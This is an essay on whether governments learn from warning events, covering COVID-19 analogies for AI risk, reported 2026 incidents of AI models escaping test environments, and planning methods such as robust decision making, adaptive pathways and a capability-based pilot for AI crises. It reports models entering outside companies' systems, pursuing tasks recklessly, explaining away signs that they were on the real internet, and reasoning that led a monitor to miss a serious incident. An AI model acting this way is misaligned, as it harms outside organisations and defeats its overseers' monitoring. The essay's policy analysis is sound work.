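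In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna (2020) argued that most institutions had wasted the opportunities COVID-19 gave them to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. A slow AI takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, should offer the same opportunities. Institutions had learned from SARS, she wrote, but those lessons did not carry over well to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. In March 2020 many people still called COVID-19 no worse than flu, and those who wanted to act early looked as if they were panicking. She expected similar failures with AI, and doubted that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

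Another safety researcher replied that although the effects of a powerful system pursuing the wrong goals would be new, the underlying causes would probably already be visible in weaker systems, where researchers could study them. Governments took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if they had years to respond to AI. But he also thought that without an obvious crisis, nothing might force a decision. A different commenter thought the pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus appeared without warning, whereas everyone would see AI changing the economy, much as everyone can see cars.

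Krakovna answered that seeing AI at work might not make people worry about stronger AI. Someone with a helpful household robot could take it as proof that the danger was exaggerated. She was not very confident in the comparison, and said the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk only slightly. Later she noticed that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. This gave her some hope because it suggested that institutions get better at handling threats similar to ones they have already faced.

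Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a harsher case in 2022. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more contagious or deadly in order to study it. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but the pandemic showed what an escaped virus could do. Soares argued that this research should be easy to restrict, because governments fund much of it and few people have a stake in it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and its danger is harder to explain. If governments could not deal with gain-of-function research after millions of deaths, he saw little reason to expect them to deal with AI after a smaller warning.

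Several people replied that Soares was drawing too much from one example, because governments had responded well to the Y2K computer bug, to the risk of loose nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, and to asteroids. One commenter suggested looking at what those cases had in common, such as whether the harm is sudden, whether it affects the people in charge, and whether a workable response already exists. Another pointed out that American campaigners normally allow six to ten years to get a major reform through, so two years after the pandemic was too soon to conclude that reform had failed. Soares's defenders answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

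Soares's example became a little weaker in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written new rules. But such measures can be short-lived. The Obama administration paused funding for some of this work in 2014, after accidents in government laboratories, and the Trump administration lifted the pause in 2017. Spending on prevention has also mostly matched what Soares would expect, as the American stockpile and vaccine budgets show.

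### What followed the incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By the next day, there were calls for new regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*).

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and on 30 July the company reported three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in records the first search had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious, and reported the fourth case in September. Meta announced a similar incident on 6 August, and Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three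 companies' systems in May. The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all happened in tests run by an outside firm, Irregular, in which the models had internet access by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified the AI developers concerned in late July.

Government testers had a similar problem. Britain's AI Security Institute announced in August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken harmful actions towards real people and organisations during its tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

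Companies responded fastest. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some of its higher-risk training. Anthropic added a monitor that can stop a model when it tries to leave a test environment, and it now asks outside testers to seal off their systems and tell the model exactly what it may access. It also called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. Joana Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea.

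Governments did much less that was new.

| Who acted | What they did by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Paused some tests, added monitoring, set conditions for outside testers | Voluntary |
| Heads of leading AI companies | Backed a slower pace of development | Statements |
| EU AI Office | Sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Enforcement of a law passed before the incidents |
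| US House Democrats | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry with no new rules |
| US Congress | Considered bills on the most advanced models | Proposals, none enacted |
| White House | Set up government vetting of advanced models before release | In place before the disclosures, and voluntary for companies |
| California | Received a request from OpenAI to strengthen its AI safety law | Proposal |

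The EU could act because it already had a law, the AI Act. By mid-October its AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and demanded more, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

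California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover that incident. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill and later signed the narrower SB 53, which its sponsor, Scott Wiener, now considers a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that by late August even OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen the law. On 30 November, four months after the first disclosures, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

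So far this fits Nate Soares's view of governments fairly well. It fits less well with the broader view that a warning event would change little. One person who replied to him in 2022 suggested that companies might slow down after a warning even if policy did not change, and another mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That looks too low when the heads of several leading companies back a slowdown within two months of the first disclosure. Backing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, though, and Anthropic itself thinks an industry-wide slowdown would need governments.

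Comparing the speed of the response with South Korea's is a little unfair. South Korean legislators acted within two months, but 38 people had died in the country's hospitals and the general public was at risk. The 2026 incidents mainly affected a few organisations, and Google said its own caused no damage. They were much closer to near misses, and legislators find it easy to put off responding to those.

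The lesson people draw from an incident also matters. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google said it did not regard its incidents as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. On that view, the main fault was in the test set-up, and sealing the test environment fixes it. Anthropic mostly took the same view in July, but by September it had concluded that its models had also explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. If that is right, better-sealed tests, like the American Ebola units, would be a good response to the last incident but would leave the general problem in place.

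Anthropic has evidence for the broader reading. It recreated elements of the incidents in simulation. In one test, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. The company is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation. It also found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

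## Can governments plan without a forecast?

Better-sealed tests prepare companies for a repeat of the 2026 incidents. Planners who want to prepare for something different usually ask for a forecast, but forecasts for transformative AI disagree by decades. Researchers have developed ways to choose a plan before anyone agrees on the probabilities. Water managers use one called robust decision making, and Dutch flood planners use adaptive pathways. Vaccine researchers have adopted a similar approach, and in August 2026 a small team tried to apply these ideas to AI.

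### Testing a plan against many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes described deep uncertainty and proposed robust decision making in a 2003 book. Planners normally estimate what will happen and choose the plan that does best on that estimate. In robust decision making, they start with a plan, often their current one, and look for futures in which it fails.

An agency and the people affected first agree on what would count as failure, what options the agency has and which facts it is unsure of. Analysts then run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different combination of assumptions about those facts. They look for the few conditions that most of the failures share. The agency changes the plan to cope with those conditions, and the analysts test it again.

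The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves about 800,000 people east of Los Angeles, tried the method because nobody could say how climate change would affect its water. Its existing plan depended on recycling more water and storing more underground. Lempert and his RAND colleague David Groves reported in 2010 that this plan became very expensive in futures where rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Reviewing the plan regularly and adding measures when shortages loomed eliminated 72% of the expensive outcomes. Also speeding up recycling and one of the storage schemes raised that to more than 80%.

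The agency still has to consider likelihood, but only at the end, when the question is narrower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sturdier plan costs $1 billion more than the current one in ordinary futures and saves $9 billion in futures where the current one fails. The sturdier plan is better on average if the probability that the current plan fails is above 10%. Ministers who can't agree on an exact probability might still agree on whether it is above 10%.

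The method depends on a computer model that is roughly right about how the system works. Hydrologists have good models of rivers and groundwater, and epidemiologists have usable models of epidemics. Nobody has a tested model of an AI emergency, so planners would have to use human judgement instead of simulations.

### Putting measures in sequence

Adaptive pathways help planners decide in what order to act. Marjolijn Haasnoot, of the Dutch research institute Deltares, and colleagues set out the method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). For each possible measure, planners work out its tipping point, meaning the conditions under which it would stop being good enough. They express this as a physical change, such as 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, rather than a date. If a new forecast shows the sea rising faster, planners expect to reach the tipping points sooner, but the order of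 the measures can stay the same.

Planners then draw a map of which measures can follow which, and try to avoid early steps that would rule out later ones. They also pick signposts, which are measurements that tell them to start on the next measure. A signpost has to come early enough to leave time for building. If a measure stops working at a sea-level rise of $T$, its replacement takes $L$ years to build and the sea rises by $r$ a year, work must start when the rise reaches

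$$S = T - rL$$

If the tipping point is 50 centimetres and building takes 20 years, the signpost is 40 centimetres when the sea rises half a centimetre a year, and 30 centimetres when it rises one centimetre a year.

The Dutch government uses this approach in its Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water. One decision concerned the IJsselmeer, a large lake separated from the sea by a dam. The lake drains into the sea at low tide, which becomes harder as the sea rises. In 2008 a government commission recommended raising the lake's level by up to 1.5 metres, which would have meant rebuilding much of the shoreline. In 2014 the government chose to install pumps in the dam and keep the winter level unchanged until 2050, with the option of raising the lake by up to 30 centimetres after that.

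The pumps gave the government decades to find out how fast the sea is rising before committing to anything larger. An expert group advises the programme on whether new measurements justify a change. In 2019, after research suggested that melting Antarctic ice could speed up sea-level rise after 2050, the government started a research programme on how the country would respond if that happened.

### Preparing for families of viruses

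Vaccine researchers cannot know which virus will cause the next pandemic, but they know which families it might come from. In the prototype-pathogen approach, they choose one or two viruses from each family and study them thoroughly before any emergency. They work out the structure of the protein the virus uses to enter cells, find which type of vaccine produces good antibodies against it, and take a candidate through early human trials. When a related virus appears, they reuse the design with the new virus's protein.

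The COVID-19 vaccines showed how much time this can save. While studying MERS, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several universities had found that two small changes hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. After the new virus's genome was published on 10 January 2020, the NIH and Moderna used the same two changes to design a vaccine within three days, and they gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March. They also relied on mRNA, a platform technology, which is a method of making vaccines that stays largely the same whatever the disease.

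In 2024, scientists advising the WHO reviewed 28 virus families and recommended research on whole families, partly to prepare for Disease X. The NIH set up a network that year to develop vaccines and antibodies against prototype viruses. But in 2025 the NIH closed a related set of centres for antiviral drugs, three years after opening them.

Knowledge of one virus does not always transfer to its relatives. The UK government points out that scientists have studied HIV for four decades and still have no vaccine for it, so its pandemic strategy does not rely on vaccines alone. The government calls for equipment, skilled people and infrastructure that can adapt to different pathogens, and asks officials to plan for five routes of transmission: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. In 2026 the health department was due to adapt its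 plan for respiratory pandemics to the other four routes.

Planning by route of transmission is a clear improvement on the old influenza scenario, because each route requires a different response. Controlling mosquitoes would do nothing against an airborne virus, and tracing contacts works differently for a disease that spreads through sex. Exercise Pegasus tested a response without immediate access to vaccines or treatments. An early finding was that British scientists need to be ready to develop tests for more virus families.

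### The 100 Days Mission

Regulators authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. In 2021 the G7 backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to cut this to 100 days. It later set up a small office, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, to track progress. The Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concluded in January that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". The report scored the world's readiness for 13 viruses, including at least one from each family that the WHO considers a priority.

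| | Goal within 100 days | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Accurate rapid tests, approved for use near the patient | Many candidates now inactive; the only late-stage Marburg test ended when its developer closed |
| Treatments | A first set of drugs with emergency authorisation | Outside COVID-19, final-stage candidates only for chikungunya, Ebola and mpox |
| Vaccines | Emergency authorisation and readiness for mass production | Ten candidates newly in first-stage trials, but only one, for mpox, newly in the final stage |

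The missing final-stage trials point to a basic problem with preparing for families of viruses. Researchers normally have to give a vaccine to people at risk of infection to prove that it works, and between outbreaks there are too few such people. The mpox vaccine, for example, moved forward during an outbreak. Regulators can instead accept evidence from animals or an antibody level known to predict protection, but the secretariat found no new use of either in the past year. Prototype research can therefore save months of design and early testing but may not shorten final-stage testing much.

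Funding has also moved the wrong way. Research funding for the priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29% in 2024, excluding two viruses the secretariat had just added. Funding for platform technologies rose by 21%, but most of it came from the US government, which cancelled its 22 mRNA projects the following year. The US government also funded nearly all the research on Marburg, MERS and Lassa fever. According to *100 Days Mission*, an article by the international vaccine funder CEPI, most of the 25 or so virus families that infect people still lack a full set of approved tests, treatments and vaccines.

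Hantaan virus, which spreads from rodents, had no approved product and nothing in human trials when the secretariat reported. Four months later, a hantavirus outbreak on the ship MV Hondius led Britain to bring home more than 20 people. The outbreak shows why it helps to prepare for virus families that seem unimportant, and how little of that preparation governments have paid for. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027, and nobody had yet settled who would continue its scorecard.

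### From scenarios to government capabilities

Biologists can list the virus families that infect people, and epidemiologists can list the routes by which diseases spread. No such list exists for AI emergencies, so planners have to decide for themselves how to vary their scenarios. Some have borrowed capability-based planning from defence. Military planners who use this method ask what their forces would need to be able to do across many possible conflicts, rather than against one particular enemy, and compare that with what the forces can do now.

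The US Department of Homeland Security applied the method to domestic emergencies. Officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to derive a Target Capabilities List, published in 2007, which covered tasks such as mass casualty care and evacuation. But 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism. The other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and pandemic influenza. A capability useful only against terrorists could therefore appear to be needed in 12 scenarios, while one useful only after natural disasters could appear to be needed in two or three.

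Britain's version is the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of whether the government could cope with the worst-case scenarios behind its planning assumptions. The UK Government says the 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and that, for the first time, a dedicated team looked for weaknesses in the assessment itself. The government says it is acting on the findings but has not published them. The planning assumptions come from the register's acute risks, which do not include AI. The assessment can therefore test whether Britain could cope with an AI-assisted cyber attack, but probably not whether it could find and shut down a model that had escaped its developer's control.

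### A pilot for AI

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which they wrote in a programme run by Arcadia Impact. They built their scenarios around four dangers and chose three yes-or-no questions, which they call binary axes, for each.

| Danger | Questions used to vary the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few organisations have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
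| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is that person entitled to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Are they entitled to use the AI this way? Do only a few have it? |
| AI and cyber attacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few have the AI? Does it act without human approval? |

Asking three yes-or-no questions about each of four dangers gives $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ possible combinations. The researchers looked for published scenarios to fit each combination, and took the most severe one when several fitted. The library has 28 scenarios, so at least four combinations have no scenario. Choosing scenarios this way makes it harder to end up with a dozen versions of the same event, as the American planners did.

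They then listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with something to act on, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario and capability, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. If there is no need, the rater leaves the remaining questions blank. The rater also scores how much the capability would help and how much it would harm others, each from 1 to 3. The scales are coarse because a small group of raters can't reliably make finer distinctions.

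A government chooses a decision rule, and the researchers count the scenarios in which a measure satisfies it. They do not add the scores into a total.

| Decision rule | A measure counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly and does no severe harm to others |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm to others |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
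| Indispensable | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | is indispensable in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Two kinds of coordination ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule: mobilising institutions, which means getting the right agencies organised and working together, and joint action with other countries. If this result holds up, a government could start on both before ministers agree how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest the inexpensive steps of naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which working relationships officials already have with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators.

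Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. The researchers rated 13 government capabilities, and up to 12 were indispensable at once in some of these scenarios, while the biological scenarios needed few. Governments would also find loss of control the hardest to improvise for. In 62% of the pairings of a loss-of-control scenario with a capability, officials could not put together what was needed in time. The figure for cyber attacks was 36%, probably because governments already have agencies that deal with them.

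These results are weak evidence about which measures governments need. The researchers rated only 13 of their 65 government capabilities, each at most twice. They did the rating themselves and describe the numbers as illustrative. Nobody has repeated the exercise with outside experts, and a full version with several raters would take thousands of judgements.

Coordination may also rank high partly because of who did the rating and what rules they used. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had already argued that AI companies' safety policies neglect coordination, and proposed a public registry where companies and agencies would file what they would do in given scenarios. The raters also had to assume that any measure that depends on the one they were rating would be available, so mobilising agencies gets credit on the assumption that somebody can then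 contain the AI. Without a way to contain it, even well-organised agencies could not help much.

### Measures worth having in any future

A no-regret measure is one worth taking however the future turns out. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a short page about its research on AGI, asks what these might be for AI but names none. Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, list several for governments: the technical expertise and international forums mentioned earlier, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and ways to track what those systems can do. They separate these from measures that make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or waiting to see how jobs change if it is not.

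Both lists include international coordination. The RAND researchers reached it by asking about timelines rather than by scoring scenarios, so the overlap makes the pilot's result somewhat more believable. "No-regret" measures still cost money. A government AI evaluator is useful even if progress stalls, because officials will still buy and regulate AI systems, but the same money could pay for a nurse. Sarma and colleagues also warn that if AGI arrives within the next few years, many of these investments will not mature in time. They advise starting immediately with whatever officials can do quickly.

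British officials could test such measures against the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June as an update of an earlier edition. The scenarios range from slow progress and less disruption than expected to a take-off with large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). They are meant to help officials check their assumptions and are not a statement of policy. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the document explores possible worlds without working out what a government would have to be able to do in them. Working that out would be a natural next step, and the Government Office for Science also supported the review of the National Capabilities Assessment.

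### Does likelihood come back through the choice of scenarios?

Critics can fairly say that a planner who refuses to estimate probabilities still relies on them, because counting every scenario once gives each an equal weight. In the American list, terrorism had a weight of 80% because officials had written 12 terrorism scenarios out of 15. Mengesha and colleagues accept this point, saying that their choice of dangers and questions limits what the method can find and that another team would have chosen differently.

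The researchers compared their library of scenarios with the government's five futures and found that every scenario could happen in at least two of them. They take this as a sign that a government can't dismiss the results. But only 14% of the scenarios fit the slowest future, called Slow Burn, so an official who thinks Slow Burn is by far the most likely would have good reason to spend less on emergency measures than the ratings imply. The researchers' preference for severe scenarios also tilts the ratings toward emergency measures.

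I would not conclude from this that planners should go back to a single forecast.

The weights in a scenario library are at least visible, so anyone who disagrees with them can change them and see whether the ranking changes. If coordination stays near the top when Slow Burn counts for half of the total, officials can stop arguing about how much weight Slow Burn deserves, whereas a drop would show that this disagreement matters. The Californian water agency used likelihood in much the same way, after finding where its plan was weak. The pilot's researchers left this step out to avoid bringing forecasts back in, but a government with a budget to divide would need it.

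### Are broad measures strong enough for the worst cases?

A no-regret rule favours measures that help a little in many scenarios over those that help a lot in a few. When the researchers counted only measures that would change the course of a crisis, the count for mobilising institutions fell to one of 28 scenarios, while the count for containing deployed AI systems rose to nine, the highest of any measure. Four of the 13 measures were needed only in scenarios that threaten human existence, and all four involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. A government that adopted only the measures ranked highest under the no-regret rule would coordinate well but might still lack the means to stop a dangerous AI system.

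Buying some of the missing measures may not help much either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response needs 12 things to work, that each works half the time if nobody has prepared it and 90% of the time if somebody has, and that they succeed or fail independently. With all 12 prepared, the chance of success is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 28\%$$

With 11 measures prepared it is about 16%, and with one it is well under 0.1%. Preparing the last measure adds about 12 percentage points, while preparing the first adds almost nothing. Spending on vaccine factories has the opposite pattern, because the first $30 billion brings a larger gain than the next $30 billion.

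The real relationship is probably less severe, because a partly successful response could still limit the damage and the pilot's raters may have called too many measures indispensable. But it is still a reason to treat the worst cases separately. A government could buy the cheap, broad measures for general use, then decide whether to pay for the whole containment package, since buying only half of it might be worse than buying all or none.

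### When to start

The pilot can help identify what a government should be able to do, but it does not cover when to fund those capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues say they left out timing deliberately. Adaptive pathways could help governments decide when, if planners can find signposts that come early enough.

AI makes this harder than sea-level rise does, because what models can do grows by doubling. If a danger appears when some measure of AI performance reaches $T$, the measure doubles every $d$ months and the response takes $L$ months to build, work must start at

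$$S = \frac{T}{2^{L/d}}$$

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their longer timelines once AI systems can finish software projects lasting several weeks on their own. Suppose officials set the danger point at 160 working hours and need two years to pass a law and train staff. With METR's recent doubling time of four months, they would have had to start when the time horizon, the length of task AI systems can complete, reached 2.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was already at nearly five hours in December 2025. With the older doubling time of seven months, they would need to start at about 15 hours, close to METR's estimate for one model early in 2026.

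Signposts suit purchases that a government can make quickly and safely delay. Emergency powers and experienced investigators take years to develop, so officials who think they may need them have to start without waiting for a signpost.

Someone also has to act when a signpost appears. Sarma and colleagues point out that policy changed little after AI systems passed professional exams and other milestones. They therefore recommend using such indicators in regular reviews rather than as automatic trip wires. In the Netherlands, the review is the job of a Delta Commissioner, who proposes an updated programme every year. The government sends it to parliament, and a dedicated fund sets aside money for the work more than a decade ahead. Britain's closest counterpart for AI is the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, whose next edition may not appear until 2029.
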